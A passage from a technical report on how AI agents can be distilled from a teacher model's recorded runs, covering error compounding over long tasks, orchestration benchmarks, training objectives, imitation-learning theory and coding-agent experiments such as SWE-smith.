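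According to the announcement, the swarm can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, and finishes up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The announcement does not report how many tokens this takes. Zhang gives 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6, but attributes these figures to the company. At one tool call per exchange, a million exchanges would record fewer than 700 runs of 1,500 calls, so copying large swarms by collecting exchanges in bulk would be slow.

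### The arithmetic of long tasks

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing the task is p^n.

| Chance that a step succeeds | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will fail most 100-step tasks. Raising that rate to 99.9% looks like a small improvement on a test of single calls, but the agent will then complete nine in ten of these tasks.

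An agent can also improve its chances by repairing mistakes. If a step goes wrong with probability ε, and the agent detects and repairs a share r of its errors, then

P(success) = (1 − ε(1 − r))^n

With an error rate of ε = 0.01 per step and n = 100 steps, repairing half the errors raises the chance of success from 0.37 to 0.61. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 0.90, the same as if the agent had made a tenth as many errors. Recovering from errors is therefore a separate skill from avoiding them, and two agents with the same error rate can differ greatly in how often they finish a task.

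Repair can also do harm. Suppose the agent catches nine errors in ten but also spoils one correct step in every hundred. Each step then has a 0.989 probability of ending correctly, and the chance of completing 100 steps falls to about 0.33, slightly lower than with no checking. The Django run in which an agent replaced its own correct repair is an example.

Checking along the way also limits how much work an error can waste. Suppose an agent has a 100-step task and completes each step correctly 99% of the time. If it discovers failures only at the end and has to start again, it will take about 273 steps on average to finish without an error. If it can test its work after every ten steps and return to the last good point, it needs about 111. These figures assume that the tests are perfect and add no steps. Anthropic's system similarly saves checkpoints so that it can resume from the point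 of failure, because restarting is expensive.

Real errors are not independent, though. In some runs, earlier mistakes appear to cause later ones, for example when an agent makes an illogical plan because of something it got wrong before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates, from a reading of failed runs, that this pattern occurred in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant questions), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (shopping tasks). The paper acknowledges that judging whether a step was correct is subjective on such tasks. If the pattern is real, an agent needs to repair errors before it reasons from them. Giving a subagent a fresh context may also help, since the subagent doesn't read the lead agent's earlier mistakes.

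### Tests with many tools and many agents

MCP-Bench, MCP-Atlas and Toolathlon connect an agent to many tool servers at once, so it must choose among unrelated services and carry results from one to another. Chen and colleagues, who trained coding models on synthetic tool-use runs, estimate the difficulty of such a chain of calls by multiplying two scores for each call. The first is higher when the agent switches to a different kind of service. The second depends on whether the arguments come from the user's instruction, a recent result or something much earlier in the run. By this measure, using a customer's address from twenty calls ago in a new shipping service is much harder than copying an order number from the last result.

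A model that passes such a test must have coordinated its calls, but it may not have divided the work well. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. Ten models each acted as the orchestrator on 400 examples of eight kinds of task, with the same harness and the same choice of subagents. The orchestrator could not use tools itself or see the whole task, so it had to delegate. The tasks include downloading a set of files, finding the cause of a computer failure, exploring a map for treasure and filling in a table from web searches.

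Each kind of task has its own accuracy measure, on a scale of 0 to 100. These are some of the results:

| Orchestrator | Average | File downloads | Failure analysis | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 87.8 | 10.0 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 5.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 67.1 | 7.1 | 35.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 8.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 11.3 |

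Kimi K2.5 came ninth of the ten, although Moonshot had trained it specifically to run a swarm. It kept more subagents working at once than any other model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer. Kimi may have done poorly because it learned to orchestrate with Moonshot's own harness and subagents, and what it learned did not suit those used in this test. A student model that copied a teacher's way of delegating could have the same trouble with subagents the teacher never used.

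Gao and colleagues also had a language model rate how well each orchestrator split the task, delegated the parts and combined the results. The orchestrators were consistently weakest at combining the results. Delegation did not always help. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone, but on file downloads it scored 34.3 as an orchestrator and 40.1 alone.

The benchmark's main weakness is that it averages very different measures. No model scored above about 10 on failure analysis or the treasure hunt, so those two tasks hardly separate the strong models. The ban on using tools is also artificial, since a sensible orchestrator would often do a small job itself. GPT-5.4 is no longer among OpenAI's strongest models, and current leaders would probably score higher.

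### Running a vending-machine business

Vending-Bench simulates a vending-machine business that an agent runs over a long period. The agent must order stock, set prices and track its money, and its score depends on what the business is worth at the end. No single decision is difficult, but the benchmark tests whether the agent can manage the business coherently through runs that may exceed 20 million tokens.

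According to Chen, Wang and Qu's summary of the original Vending-Bench results, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of unproductive behaviour, which the researchers call a meltdown, and rarely recovered. The meltdowns were not clearly linked to when the context filled up, so a larger context would not necessarily prevent them. The simple formula above predicts a steady decline with length, but in Vending-Bench some runs went well and others went very badly.

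This variation makes the score hard to interpret. One more meltdown can change a model's average considerably, and runs this long are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. As in customer service, a high average can also hide the failures that matter most to a business. The profit also depends on how the simulation models suppliers and customers.

### What belongs to the model

Orchestration, like other agent skills, is split between the model, whose share a student can learn from its outputs, and the harness. The division is roughly this:

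| Part of the work | The model's share | The harness's share |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting and ordering | Writes the plan | Supplies rules for the plan in the prompt |
| Working in parallel | Requests several jobs at once | Starts the jobs and waits for them |
| Keeping notes | Chooses what to record | Stores the notes and shortens the context |
| Delegating | Describes each subtask | Provides the subagents, their tools and fresh contexts |
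| Checking and repairing | Judges results and tries something else | Runs tests, repeats failed calls and restores checkpoints |
| Stopping | Declares the task complete | Enforces limits on steps and cost |

SwarmBench scores ranged from 25 to 50 across models with the harness held constant, so the model accounts for a large share of performance. But the benchmark doesn't show how much a better harness could add. Chen, Wang and Qu note that the same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness, and they regard separating the two contributions as one of the main unsolved measurement problems in the field.

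The first row of the table is less clear-cut than it looks. Anthropic had to tell its lead agent in a prompt how many subagents to use. A student trained on the resulting runs, with that prompt removed, might learn to choose sensible numbers itself. Its parameters would then encode a skill that the teacher's harness had supplied. Outsiders often can't tell from public information where such a skill came from. According to Zhang, the published material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describes parallel agents without disclosing whether the companies trained their models to coordinate them.

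Records of an agent's runs can also improve its harness without training the model. Kumar and colleagues took the thoughts from recorded runs, had a language model label each by type of step, and turned the most frequent types into reusable tools. These tools and an automatically written workflow raised the average score on eight tasks to 0.76, from 0.55 for the hand-built version. Part of that gain came from three tasks that programs could solve without calling a language model. Gao and colleagues' SwarmExp extracts advice from past runs and adds it to the orchestrator's context. A copier could use another company's trajectories in the same ways, though Kumar's method requires the thoughts, which commercial providers often withhold.

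A copier can record more of the orchestration when it runs on the copier's own system than when it runs inside the provider's product. A user of Claude's Research feature asks a question and receives a finished report with citations, while a customer who runs the lead agent and its subagents in their own harness can save the plan, every assignment and every reply.

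## What one model can learn from another agent's work

A developer who has saved a teacher's runs can train a student on different parts of them. The teacher can also supply material that isn't in the runs, such as new tasks for the student to train on.

### Five kinds of material

In the earlier example, an agent repaired a faulty authentication module. A teacher could help a student learn to make such repairs in these ways:

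| The teacher supplies | In the example | What the student can learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work | The corrected module | What a good repair looks like | How to find the fault |
| Actions | The commands and edits, with their results | What to do next in a given situation | The reasons, where the results don't make them obvious |
| Reasoning | Notes on which file is probably at fault | How to interpret results and plan | Whether the plan works, unless the actions come with it |
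| Tasks and environments | Another repository with a planted bug and tests | Nothing until it practises on them | Any example of a solution |
| Grades | A score for the student's own repair | Which of its attempts are better | What a still better attempt would look like |

Reasoning matters most when the agent relies on its own notes. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, study web agents whose harness shows them only the current page and their own earlier responses. In one run, the student had to order several products and report all the confirmation codes. After the first purchase, it wrote in its memory field only that it was clicking on the search box. The teacher's corrected version recorded the code there. A student that learned only which button to click next would not learn to write down what it will need later.

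Making tasks and environments takes a lot of work, and a teacher model can do much of it. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) started with more than 1,000 code repositories and kept the 77 that they could build and test. An agent running mainly on MiniMax 2.5 repaired missing dependencies and set up the containers. A language model then planted bugs in functions that the existing tests covered. This produced about 140,000 candidate tasks, which filtering reduced to 60,000. In a comparison on 25 repositories, using the tests to guide bug planting raised the share of usable tasks from 35.0% to 50.7%.

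### The training objective

Fine-tuning on a teacher's text is the usual way to distil a closed model, according to *SODA* (2026). For an agent, that text is a whole trajectory, written out as one sequence of tokens y_1, ..., y_L. Training adjusts the student's parameters θ to minimise the negative log-likelihood

L(θ) = − sum over i of m_i × log π_θ(y_i | y_1, ..., y_(i−1))

where π_θ is the probability the student gives to the next token after reading everything before it. The mask m_i is 1 if the agent wrote token i and 0 if the token came from the user or the environment.

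Suppose the teacher's next command has three tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. These tokens add 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.02 to the loss, which training reduces by raising their probabilities. The command then prints a 2,000-token test log, which is masked and adds nothing to the loss. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), He, Chen and colleagues use the same kind of mask for coding agents, keeping test logs and file contents in the context but leaving them out of the loss.

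The student therefore learns to act on test results without learning to write them. Without the mask, much of the training would go into predicting the contents of files and logs, which the environment supplies anyway. The student might also learn to invent a test result instead of running the test.

The mask doesn't separate good steps from bad ones, so if the teacher breaks a file and then repairs it, training makes both edits more likely. It also doesn't separate decisions from wording. Ishmam and Marino measured how surprising a teacher's corrections were to a student and found that the action tokens accounted for only a few percent of the loss. Most of the loss came from the reasoning, where the teacher's phrasing was unfamiliar. Much of plain fine-tuning may therefore train the student to sound like its teacher.

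### Keeping the runs that pass

Developers commonly train a student only on the teacher's runs that pass a verifier, as Kang and colleagues did. In one public collection of coding runs, 155,144 of the 258,134 attempts by the teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, passed, or about 60%. In a study by He and colleagues, a student's scores fell on all three coding benchmarks after it was trained on a teacher's unfiltered runs. They didn't test filtered runs, so their result doesn't show how much of the drop the failed attempts caused.

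Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quality, Not Just Outcome* that passing is too coarse a standard. They compare two successful runs on the same task from Pygments, a library that highlights source code. A pass-or-fail filter keeps both, although one took 36 steps and the other took 73 and included many interrupted commands and forced terminations.

They therefore scored the passing runs in that collection by their structure. A run scores higher if, for example, the agent narrows its search to fewer files, does what it just said it would do, and tries something different after an error. They then fine-tuned copies of one model on 1,024 runs each. Training on the highest-scoring runs improved the model, but training on the lowest-scoring ones reduced its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 24.4% to 21.8%, even though those runs had all passed their tests. The drop is 13 tasks out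 of 500, and the researchers trained each copy only once, so chance may explain some of it.

Filtering also changes which skills appear in the student's training data. Easy tasks will be over-represented because the teacher succeeds at them more often. Li and colleagues also left out runs longer than 32,768 tokens, which they acknowledge may contain useful examples of recovery from errors.

Han and colleagues filter individual steps. At each step, the teacher proposes several actions, and a checker that knows the hidden tests and the location of the planted bug picks the best one. This produces short runs with few unnecessary steps. However, no agent would have the checker's information in real use, so the student may see examples in which the agent goes to the bug with less evidence than it should need.

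### How mistakes accumulate

A student trained on a teacher's runs learns what to do in the situations the teacher reached. After making a mistake, the student may face a page or an error message that is not in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

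Let J be the expected total cost of a run of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the chance that the student departs from the teacher's choice in a situation the teacher reached. Then

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

The student has T chances to depart from the teacher, each with probability ε, and each departure can spoil up to T steps.

The bound is better if the student has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give it as

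J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over afterwards.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the first bound allows an extra cost of 25, equivalent to half the steps in a run being completely wrong. If u is 1, the second allows 0.5, equivalent to one such step every two runs.

Both figures are worst cases. A student with a 1% chance of departing at each step would average only about 11 wrong steps in 50, even if it got every step wrong after its first departure. Real agents often recover, but some mistakes can't be undone. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, u may be as large as T, and the second bound then also gives 25.

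*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later narrowed the first result by showing that pure imitation can avoid the quadratic growth when training uses the logarithmic loss, as in the formula above. This requires a student that can represent the teacher's behaviour with a single policy used at every step, and a teacher that always makes the same choice in the same situation. For a teacher that chooses partly at random, as language models usually do, quadratic growth is still possible unless mistakes are recoverable.

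*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that imitation did get considerably worse on longer tasks when the student had to control simulated bodies, such as a humanoid. It suggests the main cause may be that the student cannot represent its teacher's behavior. If so, the old warning about longer tasks applies mostly to a small model that copies a much larger one, and less to a rival whose model is about as capable as the teacher.

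### Teaching on the student's own attempts

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The student attempts the task, and the teacher labels each situation the student reached with the action the teacher would have taken there. The student then trains on these labels together with all the earlier ones, and the process repeats for several rounds. If a student model tends to edit the wrong file, its training data will soon include what to do after that mistake.

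On-policy distillation applies the idea to every token. The student works through a task, and the teacher reads the same text and computes how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. In one version that He and colleagues use, the signal for token y_i is

A_i = log q(y_i) − log p(y_i)

where q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. If the teacher gives a token 0.4 and the student gives it 0.1, A_i is 1.39 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives 0.01 and the student 0.5, A_i is −3.91 and training makes it less likely. The student gets a signal at every token, even in a run that fails, so He and colleagues kept the failed runs.

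In the main experiment, the student, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, worked in real repositories while the teacher, a 27-billion-parameter one, scored its tokens. The student gained a few points on coding benchmarks. In another version, the student makes its runs once, before training, and the teacher scores them once. On a second set of tasks, this reduced the computing time from 1,024 to 416 GPU-hours and still improved the student. A falling loss did not guarantee progress, however, because with one form of the loss, another student, GLM-4.5-Air, repeated itself more and more as its loss fell.

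This method requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. A developer can compute them for its own models and for open-weight ones. Closed models generally return only text, as Ishmam and Marino point out, so a copier can't use this form of the method on them.

Researchers have therefore looked for signals that need only text. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the general arrangement, in which the student makes attempts and learns from feedback based on the teacher's written output. The feedback can be a score that the teacher writes out as text or a rubric for each prompt, according to *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

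The reward can also come from a third model. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a model to tell the teacher's responses from the student's, and rewarded the student for responses that looked like the teacher's. This reward measures resemblance, so it could also favour the teacher's mistakes. Their main results are for chat prompts, where a response doesn't change an environment as an agent's actions do.

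Ishmam and Marino have the teacher correct the student's failed runs. The student first imitates the teacher's successful runs and then attempts the training tasks itself. In each failed run, the teacher identifies the first wrong step and rewrites the student's responses from there on, including the plans and notes. It matches the student's writing style so that less of the training goes into learning new phrasing. The method is limited by how well the teacher can find and correct that first wrong step.

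### Imitation before practice

Reinforcement learning lets a student practise without a teacher, but the student has to succeed sometimes. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each task, and training reinforces the attempts that score better than the others. If all 16 fail, the student learns nothing from that task. With a success rate of 0.001 per attempt, this will happen on about 98% of tasks (0.999^16). If imitation raises the rate to 0.2, it will happen on only about 3% (0.8^16).

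Imitation usually comes before reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues describe training on successful trajectories as a strong starting point for reinforcement learning, because the tests give only a single result after tens or hundreds of steps. Li and colleagues also observe that reinforcement learning for coding agents typically still relies on earlier supervised training.

A developer can also make the signal less sparse. Han and colleagues have a grading agent judge intermediate steps against a rubric. To train the grader, they use actions that their checker rejected as examples of poor choices. Easier tasks also help, since the student can solve some of them from the start.

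The argument is weaker for models that are already competent. The student model in He and colleagues' study solved 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified before they trained it, so it would have received plenty of signal from similar tasks. Copied trajectories are probably most useful for tasks the student almost never completes, such as the longest computer-use tasks. Even a small set could help there if it lets the student begin learning from practice. It would then be hard to tell how much of the student's final ability came from the teacher and how much from its own practice.

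### Written procedures

Advice extracted from past runs can help an agent without any training, as with SwarmExp. It can also be packaged as a skill, a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent reads before starting a task. A skill for adjusting a control system might include the formula to use, the required response time and a way to check the result.

In *REDACT*, Xu, He and Fung (2026) tested how much of a private skill others could recover from the runs of an agent that used it. They assembled 75 long tasks in seven fields, including chemistry, finance and engineering, with 154 skills. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, attempted the tasks with no skill, with the original skill, or with material derived from the recorded runs. This material was a new skill written by one agent, a new skill written and refined by several agents, or summaries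 of similar runs given as examples.

They measured the average share of checks passed, s, and calculated

skill transfer = (s_runs − s_none) / (s_original − s_none)

A value of 0 means that the runs were no help, and 1 means that they helped as much as the original skill.

| What the model had | Checks passed | Tasks completed | Skill transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 68.0% | 45.2% | 0 |
| Skill written by one agent from the runs | 73.5% | 53.9% | 0.65 |
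| Skill refined by several agents | 73.7% | 52.0% | 0.67 |
| Summaries of similar runs | 71.8% | 50.1% | 0.45 |
| Original skill | 76.5% | 58.1% | 1 |

Readers of the runs thus got roughly half to two-thirds of the benefit of instructions they had never seen. The benefit was largest on hard tasks, where the share of checks passed rose by 6.5 to 10.5 points, compared with 2 to 3 points on easy ones.

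The researchers' proposed defence, also called RedAct, rewrites a run before its owner publishes it. One language model lists the formulas, thresholds and other details to protect, and another replaces them with general descriptions but keeps the final answer and the order of the work. With the rewritten runs, all three methods passed 65.5% to 67.5% of checks on average, slightly fewer than with no skill. But on hard tasks, a skill that one agent wrote from the rewritten runs still added 4.8 points.

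The models attempted the same tasks that the recorded runs had solved, so the results don't show how well a recovered skill would work on a new task, although the instructions for writing skills discouraged copying answers. The experiment also concerns knowledge that the first agent had read from a file. A written skill can pass on a formula or a sequence of checks to any model that can follow it. It probably passes on much less of the judgement in a model's parameters, such as knowing when to doubt a repair that seems to work.

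## Experiments on how much imitation transfers

In 2023, several groups claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT by fine-tuning small open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests with checkable answers, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT unless the imitation data included many examples of the same kind of task. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style, which readers who didn't check the facts mistook for ability. Using a better base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

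There are two reasons to expect a different result for agents. Test suites check whether code works, so a student that copies only its teacher's style will score no better than before. The exception for tasks that the training data covers well is also more useful to a copier who wants one skill, such as repairing Python code, and can collect thousands of runs of that task.

Kang and colleagues trained some student models on a teacher's agent runs, teaching them to use a search tool and a Python interpreter, and others on a teacher's written reasoning. Students with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that learned from agent runs did about as well as students one size larger that learned from written reasoning.

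### Five thousand repairs by Claude

The best-documented experiment on coding agents is *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, April 2025). It planted bugs in 128 working Python repositories and kept the bugs that broke an existing test, producing about 50,000 tasks for $1,360 and roughly 20 hours of one researcher's time. It left out the 12 repositories that SWE-bench uses.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet then attempted 8,686 of the tasks in the SWE-agent harness, with at most 75 steps per attempt. Of its 17,906 attempts, 36% passed the tests. The researchers kept at most three successful runs per task and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on the resulting 5,016 runs. In a smaller experiment, they fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 500 successful runs by two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All scores below are for single attempts in SWE-agent.

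| Model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 6.8% |
| Student after 500 runs by the older teachers | 28.2% |
| Student after 5,016 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.2% |

The first figure follows from the reported gain of 33.4 points, which closed about 65% of the 51.4-point gap between student and teacher. SWE-bench Verified has flawed tests and public answers, but these affect both student and teacher and can hardly explain a gain this large.

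The student's remaining failures were mostly runs in which it got stuck. More than a quarter of its runs contained at least ten similar commands in a row, compared with fewer than 4% of Claude's. Typically, the student was opening one part of a file after another instead of searching it. Runs with such a sequence failed 89% of the time, and 53% of the student's failures involved hitting a limit on steps or cost. When the student finished on its own, its repair was correct 60% of the time, close to Claude's 63%. The runs it finished were probably the easier ones, so this comparison overstates the student's ability. Still, the pattern is what the theory of imitation predicts for a student that reaches situations its teacher's successful runs rarely contain.

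The student also copied habits that had little to do with success. In one comparison, the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter students on runs in which the teacher had received different kinds of bug report. Some reports included the failing test, so the teacher didn't write a script to reproduce the bug. A student trained on those runs tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 benchmark tasks, compared with 379 for a student trained on runs with ordinary reports. Their scores were 7.3% and 7.7%, well within the margin of error. This large change in habit with little change in success is a milder version of what Gudibande and colleagues saw in chatbots.

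The choice of tasks mattered too. Yang and colleagues limited each task to three runs because they found that training on runs of tasks the teacher solved repeatedly made the student worse. This doesn't seem to be because those tasks were easy. Students trained on four sets of 500 runs, arranged from mostly easy to mostly hard, scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, with no clear trend. Drawing the same number of runs from more repositories helped. A copier would therefore do better to collect one success on each of many different tasks than many successes on a few.

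### What the student already knew

In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later fine-tuned a larger student, a 72-billion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, on the same 5,016 runs. It reached 48.6%, though they allowed 100 turns per task instead of 75.

Size probably explains little of the improvement, because this student had already been trained extensively in software repair. Moonshot started from a general Qwen2.5 model and trained it on about 150 billion tokens of GitHub issues, code changes and synthetic examples, some in the form of agent runs. It then fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 and applied reinforcement learning to code repair in a fixed workflow, where the model first names the faulty file and then edits it. After this training, the model solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified in the fixed workflow with a single candidate repair. The student may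 therefore have learned from Claude's runs mainly how to use an existing ability in a new setting.

The Moonshot researchers separated the contributions by saving the model at each stage and fine-tuning every version on between 100 and 5,016 of Claude's runs. The fully prepared model needed 100 runs to match the original Qwen model's best score with all 5,016. They also tested each version trained on the full set three times on each of the 500 benchmark tasks. By their counts, the original Qwen model succeeded in about 39% of these attempts and the fully prepared one in about 48%.

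The original 72-billion-parameter model thus scored close to SWE-smith's student, which was less than half its size but specialised in code. A student without special preparation seems to reach about 40% with these data and to need something beyond them to improve further.

The preparation also helped the student benefit from longer runs. After both models were fine-tuned on the same runs, the original gained little from having more than about 50 turns, while the fully prepared one was still solving additional tasks beyond 70. The researchers suggest that the model's habit of re-examining its reasoning, learned on single questions, carried over to long runs.

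A laboratory with a strong coding model may therefore need few of a rival's trajectories to turn that model into a competent agent. The same result makes it harder to tell how much the rival contributed, because the model may already have had most of the ability.

### Returns from more trajectories

Training on more coding runs improves the imitating model, whereas Gudibande and colleagues had found that additional chatbot answers made little difference. In *Skywork-SWE*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 10,169 real repair tasks from 2,531 repositories and had several commercial and open-weight models attempt them in OpenHands, another public harness. They fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen coder on 8,209 successful runs, which raised its score from 6.4% to 38.0%. The score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of runs and had not levelled off at the largest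 number tested.

On such a curve, every doubling of the data adds the same number of points:

score = a + b × log2(N)

where N is the number of runs and b is the gain per doubling. SWE-smith's two results give a feel for the numbers. Going from 500 to 5,016 runs is 3.3 doublings and added 12 points, so b is about 3.6. If that rate continued, the student would need five more doublings, or about 160,000 runs, to reach its teacher's 58.2%. This is only an illustration. The 500 runs came from weaker teachers, which probably makes b too high, and no curve of this form can continue forever.

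More data in one harness doesn't necessarily help in another. Zeng and colleagues also tested SWE-smith's student in OpenHands, where their own model beat it by 6.8 points. This implies that the student scored about 31% there, compared with 40.2% in SWE-agent, the harness it had learned from. The two groups may have used different settings, but the nine-point drop suggests that some of what the student learned was specific to SWE-agent's tools. A copier can avoid this loss by recording the teacher in the harness that the student will use.

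### Competent students

A student that starts at 7% can learn a lot from seeing how a coding agent works, but the students in He and colleagues' experiments, from November 2026, already solved nearly 60% of SWE-bench Verified. The experiments compared plain imitation of a teacher's runs with on-policy distillation. In the distillation, the teacher scored either the student's most likely tokens at each point or only the token the student had written. "Once" in the table marks the version that needs less compute, with a single round of runs and scoring before training.

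| Student | Training | Tasks | Verified | Pro | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | – | 57.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Imitation of the teacher's runs | ScaleSWE | 54.8 | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | ScaleSWE | 59.2 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Likely tokens scored | ScaleSWE | 60.5 | 39.4 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Written tokens scored | ScaleSWE | 61.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 |
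| Qwen3.5-9B | Likely tokens scored | Internal | 61.6 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Written tokens scored | Internal | 61.3 | 38.7 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Likely tokens scored once | Internal | 60.2 | 38.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Written tokens scored once | Internal | 63.7 | 36.5 | 46.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | None | – | 59.9 | 35.8 | 41.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Written tokens scored by GLM-5.2 | Internal | 60.4 | 37.1 | 45.0 |
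| GLM-4.5-Air | Written tokens scored once by GLM-5.2 | Internal | 60.4 | 37.5 | 44.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Written tokens scored once by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Internal | 62.5 | 39.7 | 46.2 |

The figures are percentages of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, averaged over four runs. Qwen's teacher was the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. About 5,000 training tasks came from ScaleSWE and about 4,000 from the researchers' own collection.

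Plain imitation lowered all three scores, by 1.4 to 3.1 points, while every completed version of on-policy distillation raised all three. But the runs used for imitation were not filtered for success, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a student trained only on successful runs would probably recover part of the difference. A copier with access to test results would filter out the failed runs.

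The best on-policy result for each benchmark is 3 to 6 points above the student's starting score, whereas the weak students of 2025 gained more than 30 points. Differences of a point or two between versions of the method mean little, because scoring written tokens once gave Qwen its best result on Verified and Multilingual but the smallest gain on Pro.

### Tool use and computer use

The evidence outside coding is thinner. For general tool use, Chen and colleagues increased their student model's training data from 500 to 5,000 synthetic runs, and its score on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tests rose by only 3.7 points. That is about one point per doubling, far less than in SWE-smith. One possible reason is that a model simulated the tools' outputs, so extra runs may have added less new information than extra repositories would.

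In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) started with only 312 trajectories recorded by people. For each step, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet propose other plausible actions on that screen, then trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on both the human and synthetic actions. Training raised the Qwen model's success rate on a set of Windows tasks by 141% relative to its starting rate. The trained model slightly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 10% in relative terms, or a few percentage points.

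This is a remarkable gain from 312 recordings, but Claude never had to complete a task. People had already found the way to each screen, and Claude only suggested what to do there. To repeat the result, a copier would therefore need some human recordings as well as access to the teacher. The experiment still suggests that several good actions for the same screen can partly replace further recordings, which are expensive to make.

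### Weak teachers and strong ones

A student can also outperform some of its teachers in coding. Zeng and colleagues' results show this when the teachers' scores on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands are compared with the number of runs they supplied. These counts include a few runs that the researchers removed before training.

| Model | Successful runs supplied | Own score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 569 | 20.0% |
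| Qwen2.5-Max | 1,390 | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,831 | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1,315 | 38.8% |
| Student | – | 38.0% |

The student beat the first three models, which had supplied 45% of its training runs. Filtering out failed runs makes this possible. DeepSeek-V3 solved only about 13% of the tasks it attempted for the collection, and only those successes went into the student's training data. If a teacher often fails through careless mistakes, a student trained on its successes can learn to make fewer of them. Filtering can't help with tasks that the teacher never solves, because they leave no successful runs to train on. The student also had stronger teachers, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, so its lead may come partly from them.

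In SWE-smith, too, the student trained on 500 runs outperformed the weaker of its two teachers, GPT-4o, but not the stronger, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these coding students outperformed its strongest teacher.

None of these coding experiments cleanly tested whether the strongest available teacher is also the best one. The closest test is in He and colleagues' table, where GLM-4.5-Air scored about two points higher on each benchmark after learning from DeepSeek-V4-Flash than after learning from GLM-5.2, a later model from its own family. This shows that a teacher from another developer can be the better choice, even when the student and teacher divide text into different tokens that the researchers have to match approximately. But the main results don't include the teachers' own scores, so we can't tell from them whether the better teacher was also the stronger model. A clean test would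 give copies of one student the same number of successful runs on the same tasks from teachers of different strength.

### Anthropic's own research

Anthropic has studied the question with its own models. In its September 2026 account, it states that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in agentic work and tool use, coding and data analysis, and logical reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns it describes had collected. It doesn't give the experimental design, the names of the student models, the number of exchanges or the size of the gain, so outsiders can't check the claim. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that the campaigns were harmful.

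For coding, though, the public experiments make the claim quite believable. At one exchange per step, SWE-smith's 17,906 attempts took at most 1.3 million exchanges, failures included. With a limit of two dollars per attempt, they can't have cost much more than $36,000. They were enough to raise a model's score from 6.8% to 40.2%, and Anthropic attributes tens of millions of exchanges or more to some of the campaigns. How much the claim means depends on the student model, because a significant uplift is easy to obtain for a model that can barely use a coding harness. He and colleagues' results suggest that it is much harder for one that already can.

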